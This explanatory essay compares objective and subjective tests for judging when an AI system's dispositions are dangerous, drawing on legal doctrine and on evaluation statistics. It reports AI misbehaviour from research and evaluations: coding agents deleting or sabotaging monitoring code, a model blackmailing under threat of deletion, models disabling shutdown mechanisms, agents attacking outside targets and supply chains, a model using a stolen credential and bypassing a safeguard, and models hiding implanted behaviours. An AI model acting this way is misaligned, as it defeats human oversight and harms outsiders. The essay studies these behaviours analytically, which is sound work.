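# Objective and subjective tests for judging when an AI system's dispositions are dangerous

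## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial intelligence system has a dangerous disposition if it would do harm in certain circumstances, even if they never arise. Developers and regulators need a test for such dispositions, which can be objective or subjective. An objective test classes a system as dangerous if it behaves harmfully under stated conditions, whatever its motive. A subjective test classes it as dangerous if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it intended the harm. The law applies both kinds of test to people. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done, while criminal law, as *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) notes, punishes intentional harm more heavily than harm done knowingly, recklessly or negligently.

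Most of the systems in dispute are language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots are a familiar example. An agent is a language model connected to tools through software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results, so it can continue step by step, editing files or sending messages. An agent's bad command therefore runs without a person having to act on it, unlike a chatbot's bad answer, which has no effect until someone does.

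Suppose a company's coding agent deletes the code that monitors it. This case comes from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson use a similar case where the agent plants a bug in the monitoring code. The agent may have deleted the monitor because somebody had asked for faster software and monitoring slows software down, or it may have done so to act unwatched, but the files look the same either way.

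An objective test that covers ordinary coding work on monitored systems gives the same verdict on both agents, since both deleted the monitor. Under a subjective test, only the agent that deleted it to escape oversight is dangerous, because the other was just trying to work faster. The right fix also depends on which agent the company has. The essay argues that a simple pattern-matching filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough for a confused agent. An agent intent on subversion would get around the filter, so the company would need stronger and costlier measures.

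### Dispositions and their triggers

A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Its fragility is a disposition, a stable property that consists in what the glass would do if struck. A blow is the triggering condition (philosophers often say "stimulus"), and shattering is the manifestation. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object is disposed to do M (the manifestation) when C (the trigger) if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

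The word "fragile" doesn't specify C or M, and both are hard to fill in. The triggers might include twisting or shaking as well as striking, and it is unclear whether splintering counts as a manifestation. The encyclopedia therefore separates everyday words like "fragile" from explicit descriptions such as "disposed to break in response to being struck". "Dangerous" is an everyday word, and it is similarly unclear whether it covers an agent that deletes monitoring code only when a user tells it to, or one that does so unasked but only when the code is already broken. Anyone who wants to apply an objective test has to replace the everyday word with an explicit description first, and much of the argument over a given system is about how to do that.

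For a language model, the trigger can be a small feature of the situation. Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking money from investors. In the company's documents, the model found a legal review showing that the main client used the product to surveil a population. The model disclosed the problem in the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, the figure fell to zero, so the material was a trigger. They then kept the content the same and changed only the recipient, which showed an effect that could not be seen in a single run. The model disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board, 29% when it went to a reporter, 23% when it went to a regulator and 11% when it went to landlords.

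Something can also prevent a disposition from manifesting. A glass packed in protective material will survive a blow, though most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers disagree about how to describe this case, and some hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only when struck without its packing. Whichever view is right, a model inside a set of safety filters is a different object of measurement from the model alone, as Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. If the company puts a filter in front of its coding agent and the deletions stop, only the combination of agent and filter has passed the test. The filter may still fail under some conditions, just as a hard enough shake can break a packed glass.

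### Capability, propensity and a notation for both

Voudouris and colleagues write a disposition as a conditional probability:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is a behaviour, π (pi) is the context, and θ (theta) is the set of hidden properties of the system that help to produce the behaviour. The expression gives the probability of v in context π for a system with properties θ. For the coding agent, v is deleting the monitoring code. The context π includes the wording of the task, how much delay the monitor adds and whether anyone seems to be reading the logs, while θ is whatever properties the model has acquired through training. An investigator usually cannot observe θ directly, so she holds the system fixed, changes π in a controlled way and counts how often v occurs.

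The result is a curve, or a surface if several features of π vary. On this account the curve characterises the disposition, and a single average is not enough. Voudouris and colleagues illustrate this with a cup of tea. Someone dips eight makeshift indicators into it (marked tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate, two people's hands), sees five of them react, and reports that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The number rises with hotter tea, but it also depends on which indicators happened to be in the kitchen. Likewise, a harm rate averaged over a convenient set of prompts depends on which prompts are in the set.

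The notation can also be used to distinguish capability from propensity. Voudouris and colleagues use "task demands" for the parts of π that make a behaviour harder or easier to carry out, and "incentives" for the parts that make it more or less attractive. A capability is a disposition whose probability varies with the demands, and a propensity is one whose probability varies with the incentives. For example, whether the monitoring code sits in one labelled file or is scattered across forty is a task demand, while a pressing target for speed or a hint that nobody is watching is an incentive. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) less formally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do.

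The two can differ in shape as well. More capability normally means more success, and the standard model from educational testing says so in a formula, P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)). In this formula θ is a single number, the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how sharply success rises, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this cannot be right for propensities, where too much and too little can both do damage. They multiply two such curves:

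P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. One example offers a choice of $10 for certain, $30 with probability one half, or $500 with probability one in a hundred. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle bet is best. A reckless system chooses the $500 bet instead, and an overcautious one takes the sure $10. A coding agent's readiness to delete things plausibly works the same way, since an agent with too little of it cannot clear out dead code and one with too much also deletes the monitor.

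In a real test, demands and incentives get tangled. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct situations in which it could keep a goal only by doing something harmful. They split the usual harm rate into two factors:

harm rate = (share of runs that end in either the harm or a refusal) × (share of those runs that end in the harm)

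A harm rate of 10% could thus come from an agent that always reaches a decision and chooses harm one time in ten, or from one that reaches a decision in a fifth of its runs and chooses harm in half of those. In the simulated agent settings, low harm rates came mostly from runs that ended without a decision, and the rate fell further the more facts the model had to find for itself. These low rates therefore offer little reassurance about what the model would do once it had the facts. In a simpler set-up, where the model chose between two stated options, a more important goal made it more likely to choose harm, and a more severe harm made it more likely to refuse. Together, these two factors explained over half of the variation in cases held back from the fitting. All of these results come from a single model, which is not a recent one.

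### What each test has to establish

An objective test needs a harmful behaviour v, a set of contexts and a limit t. The system counts as dangerous if p(v | π, θ) exceeds t for some context π in the set. People have to choose all three, and can choose badly, but the verdict then depends on counting how often the behaviour occurs. A subjective test has no such formula. The same probabilities may be evidence of an intention, but someone still has to argue from the pattern of behaviour to the reason behind it.

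Talk of propensities makes it easy to forget the difference between how a model behaves and what motivates it. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, written in early 2024, says that these evaluations measure which behaviours a model prioritises in action, not what motivates it. It also quotes a guide from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that describes a model's propensity as whether it "wants" to do something. That description is natural, but it turns an objective finding into a subjective one. Calling a speed target an incentive for the coding agent means that deletions become more frequent when the target is present. It is a further claim that the agent was pursuing speed, or anything at all.

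People tend to confuse three questions about an AI system: whether it did harm, whether it would do harm elsewhere, and whether it meant to. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues that shows how much the answers can differ. In a staged scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was threatened with deletion. It blackmailed a human in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to analyse what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% of runs without that instruction.

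The model did blackmail someone inside the simulation. Whether it would do so elsewhere evidently depends a great deal on one sentence of the prompt, though 18% is still worrying. Neither percentage shows whether the model meant harm, was trying to preserve itself, or was playing out the story that the prompt had set up. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly cautions that harmful acts under the staged conditions of a stress test do not mean that deployed models have malicious objectives.

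### Four combinations of behaviour and motive

Behaviour can be harmful or harmless, and the motive behind it can be benign or malign, so there are four kinds of case. The table describes the coding agent in each case and shows the verdict each test gives if the evaluator gets the facts right.

| Behaviour | Motive | The coding agent | Objective test | Subjective test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Malign | Deletes the monitor to act unwatched | Dangerous | Dangerous |
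| Harmful | Benign | Deletes the monitor to reduce delay | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
| Harmless | Malign | Would like the monitor gone, but leaves it alone for now | Not dangerous, unless the stated conditions include one in which it acts | Dangerous |
| Harmless | Benign | Reports that the monitor is slow and asks what to do | Not dangerous | Not dangerous |

Harm from a benign motive is well documented. Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied models that, while solving mathematics problems, disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed not to. The models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. The behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, disappeared once the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists this among ten alarming behaviours with benign explanations.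 The ten were chosen to show that alarming behaviour can have a benign explanation, so the list cannot show how common such explanations are.

The clearest examples of harm with a malign motive are ones that researchers construct, because they then know whether the motive is malign. The same essay sketches two agents whose records both show a payment to "jack.thompsom" instead of the proper recipient, "jack.thompson". One agent has a prompt that gives it the secret side job of paying the wrong account. The other did the honest task, and the researchers then changed every "thompson" in its record to "thompsom". Only the first record contains a betrayal, but an objective test that looked at the payment alone could not distinguish the two and was not meant to.

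The main worry about relying on observed conduct is that harmless behaviour may hide a malign motive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a near example. The researchers built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, which the model does not disclose when asked directly. A model with such a loyalty can presumably do a great deal of routine work without the loyalty making a difference. An objective test can still catch it if someone thinks to include a situation in which the loyalty would show. The researchers implanted a behaviour, though, so calling it a motive already involves some interpretation.

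The word "benign" is also too broad. An agent that deletes the monitor to reduce delay may not have recognised that the deletion was harmful or unwanted, in which case it made a mistake. But it may instead have recognised that its developer would object and deleted the monitor anyway to save time. That is a knowing violation, even though the agent had no wish to escape oversight. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts the knowing violation as misalignment, but the same agent would pass the subjective test if intent requires that the agent chose the deletion because it removed monitoring.

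## Objective and subjective tests in law

An engineer who deletes a monitor without realising what it does is in a different legal position from one who knows her employer will object. American criminal law commonly ranks states of mind on four levels. The definitions in the table come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages. In the engineer example, the harm is a system running without oversight.

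| Level | Definition | The engineer who deletes the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Consciously desires the result | Wants the system to run unwatched |
| Knowledge | Is aware that the result is practically certain to follow | Wants faster software, and knows that the system will run unwatched |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Suspects that the file does the monitoring, and deletes it without checking |
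| Negligence | Is unaware of a substantial risk, but should be aware of it | Has no idea what the file does, though a competent engineer would have found out |

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness are subjective standards, because the prosecutor has to prove what the defendant wanted or was aware of. Negligence is an objective standard that compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, so she can be negligent even if she never thought of the risk. Courts use the same standard when an injured person sues for damages. Under strict liability, which covers some defective products and dangerous animals, the person suing does not have to prove carelessness.

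Even under a subjective standard, courts rely mostly on outward evidence. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that courts ordinarily infer intent from a person's actions and the circumstances. Courts also treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if she knew it. They convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended.

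### Why a court chose a subjective standard

From 2014 to 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. In some of them he imagined her death. She blocked him repeatedly, and each time he opened a new account. She stopped walking alone and cancelled some performances. Colorado prosecuted him under an objective standard, so it only had to show that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. A jury convicted him.

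The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the judgment. Under Justice Kagan's majority opinion, whether a message is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, regardless of the sender's state of mind. But to punish the sender, the state must also prove that he was at least reckless about whether others would take his words as threatening violence.

Kagan rejected an objective standard because it would deter people from saying things that are legal, not because she thought unintended threats do less harm. Speakers may be unsure where the line falls, fear that a court will get it wrong, or want to avoid the cost of a trial. Lawyers call this deterrence a chilling effect. The Court accepted that its rule would let some people who make real threats go free, because prosecutors cannot always prove what a defendant was thinking. It required only recklessness because requiring purpose or knowledge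 would let more of them go free, presumably with less and less benefit to lawful speech.

According to the ABA Journal's *SCOTUS overturns 'true threats' conviction*, Justice Barrett wrote in dissent that the majority "unjustifiably grants true-threats preferential treatment". She compared true threats with, among other things, false commercial speech, which courts judge by an objective test. Justice Kagan replied that commercial speech is less vulnerable to chilling than most other speech. By her reasoning, the case for a subjective standard is weaker where the threat of liability is less likely to silence the speaker.

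### Entrapment and predisposition

The dispute in Counterman's case was about what he understood when he sent his messages. Entrapment is a defence for someone whom government agents induced to commit a crime, and in these cases courts also have to decide what the person was disposed to do. American lawyers disagree about whether the defence should depend on the defendant or on the inducement.

Under the subjective test, the court considers whether the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Sorrells v. United States* (1932) that agents may not implant a criminal disposition in an innocent person's mind and then prosecute that person for the resulting crime. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), it distinguished a trap for the "unwary innocent" from a trap for the "unwary criminal". *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), which builds on both decisions,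 shows how hard it can be to prove that a defendant was predisposed before agents approached them.

Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had ordered two magazines containing nude photographs of minors, which was legal at the time. Congress then made it a crime to receive sexually explicit images of children by post. Over the next two and a half years, two government agencies approached Jacobson through five invented organisations and an invented pen pal. Some of the letters argued that restricting such material was censorship. He eventually ordered an illegal magazine, and agents arrested him. In his house they found the two original magazines and what the government had sent him, but no other sign that he collected such material.

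The Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four. The majority agreed that Jacobson was predisposed to break the law by the time he placed the order. But the prosecution had to prove that he was predisposed before the agents first approached him, and after 26 months of mailings, the order alone could not show this. His earlier purchase was also weak evidence because it was legal. The majority added that if he had promptly accepted a simple offer, he would probably have had no entrapment defence to put to the jury.

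The prosecution needed to show p(v | π, θ), the probability that Jacobson would commit the crime (v) when offered an ordinary opportunity (π), given his character before the first letter (θ). But it had observed him only after a long campaign that may have changed his character. Researchers who test AI systems in staged scenarios have a related problem, because the staging may produce the behaviour they report.

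Under the objective test, the court ignores the defendant's character and in effect considers whether the inducement would have moved a normally law-abiding person. The best-known version is section 2.13 of the Model Penal Code, a model statute from the American Law Institute. It allows the defence if agents used persuasion that creates a substantial risk that people who were not otherwise ready to commit the offence would commit it. Justice Roberts favoured this kind of approach in *Sorrells*, as did Justice Frankfurter in *Sherman*, but the majority of the Court has kept to the predisposition test.

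The tests can produce opposite results. An experienced drug dealer who agrees to a sale only after an agent offers him an absurd sum has a defence under the objective test but probably not under the subjective one. The reverse is true of an unusually suggestible person who gives in to mild persuasion.

These labels do not correspond exactly to the two tests for AI systems. A predisposition is a disposition, and a court can often establish it from behaviour, such as readily accepting an offer, without determining the motive. The objective entrapment test measures only the strength of the trigger, not the defendant's dispositions. Still, anyone interpreting a harmful response needs to know how strong the trigger was. If almost anybody would have given in, the fact that one person did is weak evidence about him in particular.

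### Liability for animals

The law of animals more closely resembles an objective test for AI systems, because nobody has to decide what a dog or a horse intended. Gervais and Nay describe how owners and keepers in the United States are strictly liable for harm from animals that they knew had dangerous propensities.

English law has a similar rule in section 2(2) of the Animals Act 1971, which covers animals that do not belong to a dangerous species. A keeper is liable for damage if three conditions hold. First, the animal was likely to cause that kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage it caused was likely to be severe. Second, that likelihood came from characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or normally have only at particular times or "in particular circumstances". Third, the keeper, or certain people connected with the keeper, knew of those characteristics.

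The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, interpreted the second condition in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Something unknown had frightened a group of horses, which broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with Mr Mirvahedy's car. Horses do not normally bolt, but bolting is normal when they are terrified. By three votes to two, the Lords held that this was enough to meet the condition, so the keepers were liable even though nobody had shown that they were careless.

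Section 2(2) therefore has the main parts of an objective test of a disposition: a harmful behaviour, a triggering condition and a likelihood. Its subjective part concerns the keeper, who must have known about the danger. The drawback of the majority's reading is that almost any harmful behaviour is normal for an animal in some circumstances, so the rule could make many ordinary animals dangerous in law. An objective test for AI systems would have the same defect if its conditions included every prompt anyone could write.

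Gervais and Nay think AI systems differ from animals in an important way because people engineer AI systems and can often trace the systems' conduct to design choices. People also breed and train guard dogs, so the difference is one of degree. But a developer controls much more about a model than a farmer does about a horse, and that is a reason to expect more of the developer.

### Ayres and Balkin's argument for objective standards

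Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should not make liability depend on what an AI program intended. Both are law professors at Yale. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do.
2. When the law demands more than an objective standard, the best justification is that this protects human liberty and avoids deterring innocent conduct.
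3. Programs have no liberty to protect, and fear of the law cannot deter them from speaking.
4. Courts should therefore apply objective standards to the use of programs or, where a rule requires intent, ascribe intent to them. Either way, the people and companies behind the program bear the liability.

Ayres and Balkin state the first premise without arguing for it, and they limit it to the programs that existed when they wrote. Their argument depends little on this premise, because their reason for dispensing with a subjective standard would still apply to a program that had intentions but no liberty that the law should protect. They also have a practical reason, which is that if liability requires intent and programs have none, a company could escape liability by giving a job to a program instead of an employee. They hold that in general nobody should get a lower duty of care by making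 that substitution.

The premise about liberty fits *Counterman*, which they cite, better than it fits the rest of criminal law. Most people think a deliberate killer deserves a heavier punishment than a careless driver who also causes one death, and that judgement has nothing to do with deterring innocent conduct. Gervais and Nay accordingly treat the guilty mind as a foundation for moral blame and for justifying punishment.

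On most views a program cannot deserve punishment, so desert gives no reason to return to a subjective standard for programs, though it still matters for the people responsible for them. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would require only that those who design, maintain and implement the program act reasonably. This is plausible for deciding who pays compensation, and their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, mainly concern civil claims. In criminal law, however, it would let a court punish an engineer for a crime of intent when she had only been careless.

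The premise about deterrence is true of programs but leaves out the companies that run them. A company that is liable for its model's false statements about politicians may train the model to avoid discussing politicians, and users would lose accurate information along with the errors. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not protect a speaker who knowingly defames a public figure just because listeners want to hear it. But the law protects honest mistakes about public figures so that people are not afraid to make true statements, and programs would lose that protection. A negligence standard limits the damage because it requires reasonable precautions, not perfect accuracy. Kagan's remark about commercial speech also helps, though a chatbot's answer about a politician doesn't become advertising just because a company sells the chatbot.

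Ascribed intent is the least convincing part of the proposal. Ayres and Balkin want courts to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and they say courts already do this in cases of intentional injury. The passage they cite, from an influential summary of American case law called the Restatement (Second) of Torts, is narrower. It covers an actor who acts knowing that the consequences are certain or substantially certain. Under their much broader presumption, a coding agent that deleted the monitor by mistake would count as intending the loss of oversight if the loss was foreseeable. That may be a sensible way to decide who pays, but the test is objective even though it is phrased in terms of intent, and an engineer could not use the verdict to work out why the agent deleted the monitor.

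Ayres and Balkin's defamation example is more persuasive because it does not rely on ascribed intent. A user asks a language model to list a person's crimes, and the model invents several. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model like a defective product rather than a careless journalist. The court would examine whether the model's designers took reasonable care over the training material, filters, testing, updates and warnings. The user's intent still counts, because the user is human. If he wrote the prompt to get damaging claims about a public figure, without caring whether they were true, and then published them, he acted with actual malice, the state of mind American law requires for defamation of public figures.

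Reasonable care depends on what a developer could foresee, and agents make harm harder to foresee. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that an agent may reach a harmful result by a path that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. The developer may then have taken reasonable care, leaving the victim without compensation. Gervais and Nay suggest mandatory insurance, pooled compensation funds or liability for the whole enterprise in cases where proving negligence is unrealistic.

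### Conduct that looks intentional

Gervais and Nay object to Ayres and Balkin's starting point. They regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, so a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose without deciding whether the system has a mind. They propose five factors: how far the system acts on its own initiative, whether it persists towards a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting is.

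Only initiative and persistence have much to do with purpose. The other factors are reasons for holding somebody responsible. Opacity is an especially odd sign of intention, because it favours treating an act as intentional when nobody can explain why the system did it. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their factors do not establish intent in any deeper sense, so a finding of intent under their approach is not evidence that a system had a malign motive.

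They also report two experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a working server while dealing with faults, including missing software, permission errors and a corrupted configuration. Across 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often with all four kinds of fault active than in the mildest trials, apparently because it then dropped the failing approach altogether. In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached agreement every time, and they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

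Courts treat persistence like this as evidence of purpose in people. In the server experiment, though, the goal came from the instructions, so the result shows that the agent kept to its task, not that it had aims of its own. A simple script that tried one method after another would also have a goal drift of zero, but the experiment did not include one for comparison. The article does not name the model or give the completion rates. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed the experiments, ran them and made the first evaluation with little human steering, which is another reason to replicate them. The invented budget ceilings are more interesting because nobody asked for them. But bluffing is common in human negotiations, and a model could have learned it from its training text.

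*AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* (Nay, 2026) reports that the average "intentionality score" of Anthropic's models rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Domain experts assigned the scores after considering the system's autonomy, persistence, signals of reliance or assent, and how far it departed from the prompt while still pursuing an intelligible objective. This rating needs more scrutiny than it has had.

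Nay does not give the scale, the number of experts, how closely they agreed or which tasks they watched. If the maximum is 10, a small model from early 2024 already scored most of the way to the maximum, which suggests that the score does not distinguish very well between models. The score may also reflect capability, because a better model can keep a task going for longer whatever its propensities.

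Nay has a commercial interest too. He is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, whose engineers took part in the work. The company says it is building legal infrastructure for an economy that AI agents largely run, and it stands to gain if courts give legal weight to what agents do. The scores may still be right, but they deserve little weight until somebody publishes the method.

The two pairs of authors are closer on who should bear liability than their language suggests. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood and criminal guilt for AI systems and keep responsibility with developers, deployers and users. They add an argument about the state of mind of those people. A company that has watched its agents work around obstacles and bluff in negotiations cannot easily claim later that it was unaware of the risk. If it declined to test for such behavior in a high-risk setting, a court might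 treat the avoidance as knowledge. The results of an objective test on a model could therefore help prove recklessness, a subjective standard, against the company that deployed it.

### Blame and prevention

Courts assign blame for what a particular person did, but preventing harm means dealing with acts that have not happened yet, and the precautions needed may not depend on mental state. A horse that bolts, for example, needs a better fence whatever its state of mind. Criminal law is partly preventive. Endangerment offences punish people for creating a serious risk even if nobody gets hurt, and Gervais and Nay suggest using them against reckless deployment of AI. *Law-Following AI* proposes acting earlier still, by having designers build agents for high-stakes settings, such as government, to obey the law.

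Liberty and desert are reasons to be careful about blaming people, but they don't justify leaving a harmful disposition in a program just because the program meant no harm. Motive can still matter for prevention, a point Ayres and Balkin had no need to discuss because they were writing about liability. If an investigator could tell whether an agent had deleted the monitor to reduce delay or to act unwatched, she could better predict what it would do in untested situations, even if it deserved no blame either way.

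## The objective test: harmful behaviour under stated conditions

Anyone who fences in a horse needs to know when it is likely to bolt and how often, and anyone who applies an objective test to an AI system needs the same information about harmful behaviour. The test becomes usable once somebody has specified:

- the system, such as a model alone or a model with its safety filters
- the harmful behaviour
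- the conditions, and how much weight each one gets
- the highest acceptable rate of the behaviour, t
- the number of times people will use the system, N

A full test for the coding agent that deletes its monitor might be that the agent is dangerous if, with its standard filters and an expected million customer tasks a day, it disables monitoring code without permission in more than one in ten million tasks. That limit allows about one such incident every ten days.

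The limit, t, has to depend on the number of uses, because the same rate of harm produces more harmful acts when a system is used more. If people will accept at most H harmful acts in N uses, then t = H/N. A rate of one in 10,000 means one harmful act a century for a tool that someone uses a hundred times a year, but a hundred a day for one that handles a million tasks daily. For harms that are unacceptable even once, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one in N independent uses, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of harm in each use. If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one disaster in a million uses is 63%.

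### Defining the harm

Many common words for harmful AI behaviour, such as "deceive", "sabotage" and "scheme", refer to states of mind. An objective test instead needs a description of behaviour that an outside reviewer could check against the logs. For example, "acted on a target outside the authorised scope" works if someone wrote down the scope beforehand.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had to make such a count after one of its cybersecurity evaluations went wrong in summer 2026. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Investigators catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with the logs and the list of permitted targets could repeat the count without considering what the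 agents were trying to do.

The institute then built a simulation to measure how often models behave this way. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave models hacking challenges that listed certain networks as in scope. In the scenarios, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that its target uses, which here would have meant tampering with an outsider's open-source code. Other language models simulated every response from the environment, so no attack reached a real system. The researchers generated 100 scenarios, ran each five times for up to 200 turns, and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

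They sorted each run by how far it went. A model could research an outsider or build an attack on its own machine without affecting anyone else. Creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and delivering a malicious payload all had effects outside the scope. "Fake" and "malicious" can be defined by outward facts, even though they sound like descriptions of a state of mind. A fake identity could be an account in the name of someone who does not exist, and a malicious payload could be code that would run unrelated commands on other people's computers.

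Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra delivered a payload in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of scenarios. These rates probably underestimate how often the models would eventually deliver a payload, since some runs used up their budget while the model was still stuck on an earlier stage.

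Astra asked the user for permission in 82% of runs of the ten scenarios that had provoked it most in early testing, and each time the same automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sol never asked. That difference may matter to someone assessing intent, but an objective test counts an attack the same whether or not the system asked first.

Some harms are harder to count because no single act amounts to the harm. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. It could not send evidence of a misleading safety claim outside the company. Instead it gave a hesitant employee the evidence, reminded her of the stakes and drafted a question, which she posted to researchers at other companies. The researchers had no reliable automated way to score this coaching,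 because most of the steps looked reasonable on their own. They counted only cases in which the model itself sent confidential information out, which made the count reliable but excluded the coaching that had worried them. Opus 4.5 scored 0 out of 20 in the final version of the scenario.

### Average-case, worst-case and deployment-weighted tests

Once researchers have a rate for each condition, they need a way to combine the rates. An average-case test gives every condition equal weight, while a worst-case test uses only the highest rate. A deployment-weighted test gives each condition a weight equal to its share of real use. With k conditions, rates p_1 to p_k and shares of use w_1 to w_k:

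average case = (p_1 + … + p_k) / k

worst case = the largest of p_1, …, p_k

deployment-weighted = w_1·p_1 + … + w_k·p_k

The results can be very far apart. The figures below are invented for the coding agent.

| Situation | Runs in which it deletes the monitor | Share of real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task, monitor not involved | 0% | 99.9% |
| Speed target, and the monitor causes delay | 2% | 0.09% |
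| The same, plus a note that nobody reads the logs | 30% | 0.01% |

The average is 10.7%, the worst case is 30% and the deployment-weighted rate is 0.0048%. With a limit of 1%, the agent fails the first two versions of the test and passes the third. At a million tasks a day, it would still delete 48 monitors a day.

The average-case figure is the hardest to defend, for the same reason as the tea's "temperature", because adding seven ordinary tasks would have cut it to 3.2% with no change in the agent. The deployment-weighted figure predicts harm only while usage stays the same and nobody deliberately chooses the conditions. An attacker who knows about the note can use it every time, which raises the third row's share of his tasks from 0.01% to 100%. The worst-case figure is the relevant one for such an attacker. However, almost any system will do something harmful if a worst-case test covers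 a wide enough set of conditions, as English judges found with horses.

GPT-6 Astra is a real system that does well on one version of the test and badly on another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. If both models faced the same tasks, the rates are about 0.06% and 0.13%. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard.

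Astra was therefore the safer model on OpenAI's tasks and the more dangerous one in the institute's simulation. If both tests set a limit of 0.1%, Astra would pass OpenAI's and fail the institute's. The results are compatible because OpenAI sampled ordinary work, while Souly and colleagues averaged over scenarios they had designed to elicit one kind of attack. The two groups also counted different harms, and the institute's figures are for a model without its cyber filters.

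OpenAI describes Astra as "better aligned" than Sol, partly on the strength of the Codex simulation. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, objects to drawing any such conclusion from flag counts on mundane tasks. The objection is fair, because "aligned" suggests good behaviour well beyond the tasks in the sample. It does not refute the narrower claim that Astra drew fewer flags on that sample. But that claim covers only work inside OpenAI, and customers may use the model quite differently.

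### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a harmful act. Its true rate of harm may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1% per run. At a million runs a day, the company therefore cannot rule out 1,000 harmful acts a day, though the true number may be zero. To rule out more than one a day with the same confidence, it would need about three million clean runs.

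The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and that the graders catch every harmful act. Three thousand runs of one prompt give a tight bound for that prompt but very little information about any other. If the graders miss a fraction m of harmful acts, the bound rises to 3/(n(1 − m)), so missing half of them doubles it to 0.2%.

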